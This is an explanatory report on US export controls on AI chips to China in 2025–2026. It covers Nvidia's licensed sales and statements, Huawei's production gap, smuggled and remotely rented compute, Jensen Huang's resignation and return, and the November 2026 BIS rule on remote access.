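In its August forecast, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China for the quarter ending October 25. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and the H20. The quarter was by far its best under the new arrangements, but these sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. A 25% tariff on them would come to $600 million if customs valued the chips at their selling price and all of them passed through the United States.

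It is hard to say how many chips the $2.4 billion in licensed sales covered. Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If the $2.4 billion had paid for those 600,000 chips, the average price would be $4,000, a third of the price of the much weaker H20, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as licensed sales to China that quarter. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which better fits the deliveries of about 10,000 per company.

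On November 17, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, confirms the sales figure and the halt. The most likely explanation is the stock of chips in Hong Kong, since Nvidia has little reason to send more while Chinese buyers cannot import those. A change in US policy is also possible, but no public document points to one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes in a rule BIS issued that week, and the H200 review policy is not among them.

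As of early December 2026, a Chinese company that wants H200s must be one of the ten buyers Washington has approved, and Nvidia needs a US license for the sale. The chips are subject to the 25% tariff if they enter the United States on the way, and the buyer needs Beijing's permission to bring them into the mainland. Even a company that meets all these conditions cannot currently get new H200s from Nvidia.

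## How did the coverage treat the US–China competition for compute?

Most of the traceable CNBC headlines from 2025 about the competition for compute (the computing power available to train and run AI models) reported what Nvidia said about it. Nvidia argued that export controls cost American companies sales and help their Chinese rivals. The evidence up to December 2026 supports the claim about sales. Chinese chipmakers still produce far less computing power than Nvidia, but Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall with smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

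### Whose statements CNBC carried

Burke and Benson of Gamers Nexus, a computer hardware outlet, cite ten CNBC stories from February to August 2025 in their timeline of the chip controls. Six of the headlines report statements by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, one reports a White House statement, and three describe what governments did or planned. The headlines do not show how much space the articles gave to critics. Burke and Benson also deliberately included Nvidia's statements, so their selection may overstate how often CNBC led with the company.

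In five of the six stories, Nvidia was responding to someone else. On April 30, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called for tighter export controls and better enforcement. It cited smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" by such methods.

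Burke and Benson link to customs announcements from Hong Kong and mainland China, and to a Tom's Hardware headline saying that smugglers have used both methods. Nvidia had a point that its largest systems, which weigh nearly two tons according to Huang, are hard to smuggle, but a single graphics card is easy to hide. The lobster story has little bearing on the more serious allegations, which concern whole servers shipped with false paperwork. Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, since Nvidia wanted to sell in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

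In May, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia planned a research center in Shanghai. Nvidia told CNBC it was not sending GPU designs to China to be modified to comply with export controls. The denial did not address whether the center would go ahead or what else its engineers would work on.

The same month, Huang told Bloomberg there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In July, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China. In response, Nvidia told CNBC that building data centers from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", because the company services only authorized products. That argument doesn't show that smuggling isn't happening, and the buyers presumably thought the chips were worth the money.

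Nvidia told CNBC in July that its chips had no "backdoors", in response to Beijing. Five days later, it also ruled out kill switches in a blog post. Both statements were about chips Nvidia already sold. Beijing could still worry about future chips, because a bill introduced in Congress in May would require advanced chips to verify their location, and in August a US official told Bloomberg that the government was discussing changes to chips for that purpose.

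### Huang's argument

In the sixth story, from the Computex technology trade fair in Taiwan in May 2025, Huang called the export controls "a failure." He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, and CNBC's headline attributed the claim to him. He also argued that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster. A week later he told investors that China has half the world's AI researchers, and that the company whose technology wins there is positioned to lead globally.

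Market share doesn't measure how much compute buyers get. Suppose a Chinese company wants 100 H100s but has to settle for 50 H20s and 50 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Nvidia's share of its purchases falls from 100% to 50%. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed and the 910C about 76%, so together the chips equal about 45 H100s. Huawei has taken sales from Nvidia, as Huang says, but the buyer also gets less than half the compute it wanted, which is what supporters of the controls intend.

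Huang's argument is stronger over the long run. Huawei can spend its extra revenue on research, and Chinese developers who have to use its chips will write software for them. Some Chinese chips are also getting better. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX published results in which its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected metrics. A manufacturer's own benchmarks are weak evidence, though, and a good chip adds little to national compute until someone can mass-produce it.

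### Huawei's production limits

Huawei's main difficulty is making chips in large numbers. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. They rate Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, at one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two gaps suggests that Nvidia would add roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

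The performance gap depends on how the chips are rated. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the older 910C at 0.76 of an H100, but Somala and Bye put the newer 950 at half an H100. This is probably because the comparisons use different number formats. If every Huawei chip were as good as a 910C and every Nvidia chip were worth 2.5 H100s, which is Epoch AI's other rating for the B300, Nvidia would still produce about 13 times as much compute as Huawei.

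Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, because US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Huawei plans to compensate by connecting up to 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but chips far apart in such a large system exchange data more slowly. It also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, about two years after Nvidia reportedly will. Somala and Bye assume that China won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. If it gets them earlier, the gap could close sooner.

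These limits come mostly from the controls on manufacturing equipment, while Huang was objecting to the controls on chips. One could support the equipment controls and still want Nvidia to sell in China, on the theory that each Nvidia chip takes a sale away from Huawei. That theory holds only if Huawei has chips to spare. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it does not have enough even for its home market. While the shortage lasts, most of the chips Nvidia sells in China would add to the country's compute instead of replacing Huawei's. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports also suggest that it will protect Huawei's market whatever Washington allows.

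### What DeepSeek's H800s show

Critics of the controls often point to DeepSeek, whose V3 model came close to the best American models in December 2024 at a low reported cost. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days.

The H800 matched the H100's computing speed, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence of what skilled engineers could do with chips that the 2022 rule had failed to restrict, but much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule. V3's final 57-day training run would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s if computing speed were the only constraint. DeepSeek also needed more compute than that figure suggests, because the 57 days exclude the experiments before the final run.

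How DeepSeek got its chips is in dispute. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had used shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Even if DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on lawfully acquired H800s, it could have used other chips for other models.

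Supporters of the controls can cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Liang had an obvious reason to want the ban lifted, but later reporting is consistent with what he said. According to Burke and Benson, The Information reported in June 2025 that a shortage of Nvidia chips in China had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Efficient software doesn't remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips, because a developer that halves the compute a model needs can use the other half to train a second model or a larger one.

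### Data centers in the two countries

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate the site's power capacity. They then used Huawei's chip sales from four months before each building opened to work out which chips it had probably installed.

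The result was about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. China could in principle make up for smaller sites by building more of them, so this comparison is better evidence about the largest single training runs than about each country's total compute.

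China has plenty of data center capacity for more chips. SemiAnalysis tracks data centers of all kinds, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts US capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China's at over 24. That is a US lead of 2.3 times, far smaller than Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in new compute. China mainly lacks chips, so companies there have looked for them elsewhere.

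### Smuggled chips

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) note in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that this excludes the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 1.5 gigawatts could run 750,000 to 1 million chips. If those chips are about as fast as H100s, they would provide at least nine times the compute at Horinger.

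The public evidence comes from trade statistics. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the server, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears as trade between the two only in China's figures. The gap shows that many servers take an indirect route, but the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which China is allowed to buy.

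Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The servers that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a typical price for AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. They estimate the total for 2026 at $11 billion or more. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would need 330 to 440 megawatts, less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts.

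The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data, including its belief that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. Some of the $11 billion may also be legal, because Nvidia had licenses to sell H200s in China in 2026. Large-scale smuggling is still the best explanation for so many expensive servers taking this route, but 1.5 gigawatts is one firm's estimate, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

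Governments had been acting against smuggling since 2025. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted chips, and the US Justice Department arrested two people in California. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had hidden location trackers in some server shipments. Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion was already hard to defend when he made it, three months after the Singapore arrests.

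### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China. For example, it can rent computing time in a data center in Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and get back a trained model. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed this if the owner of the chips was not Chinese. Parekh (2026) makes this point in *AI*, responding to a Wall Street Journal investigation of what it called Huang's "backdoor route". He argues that the US government deliberately chose a system in which such rentals were legal.

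Chinese developers get compute from both rented and smuggled chips, but Washington has more control over the rented ones. It can require the data center to get a license or drop a customer, but it can do very little about a chip already in China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that estimate is right, the controls have limited China much less than Huawei's production figures alone would suggest.

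According to Grunewald, Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The rentals were known, but US officials have also investigated whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports.

### Huang's resignation and the November rule

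Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises US security concerns* (2026) reports that China denied trying to ensnare him, and that Nvidia said it had no reason to believe its secrets or national security had been compromised. Singapore had investigated the executive over suspected false declarations about servers, not espionage, and found insufficient evidence of an offense. It barred her from returning because it suspected her of giving inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed.

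Huang returned eleven days later. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board had ruled out his return only six days before. Nvidia said that input from senior US officials had left the board confident that he posed no national security risk. The company is still investigating and has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reports that lawmakers and states are also asking whether Nvidia evaded the rules. These events don't settle whether the controls work, but they give readers more reason to check Nvidia's statements about smuggling against other sources.

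Between the resignation and the return, the government restricted chip rentals. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal, but officials and lawmakers had been working on the problem for much longer. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the rule as "long-awaited". The scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

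The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It adds two license requirements:

- **Data centers that serve Chinese companies.** An exporter needs a license for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows they are going to a data center that provides a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts for online retailers and social media are exempt.
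- **Five countries with a high risk of diversion.** Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license whoever the customer is, unless the company receiving them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, combined across all the data centers an operator has linked together. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 would be 2.7 times the threshold, so the rule covers rentals much smaller than that.

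The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule on remote access a "logical extension" of existing controls, since Chinese companies already needed a license to own such chips abroad. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes export rules itself.

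The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had told CNBC that the Biden rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. The replacement applies to fewer countries, but it calls for data centers to identify their customers' ultimate owners and add up the compute they sell to those customers.

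The effects were quick. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS will review their applications case by case, so it is not yet clear how many data centers will have to drop their Chinese customers.
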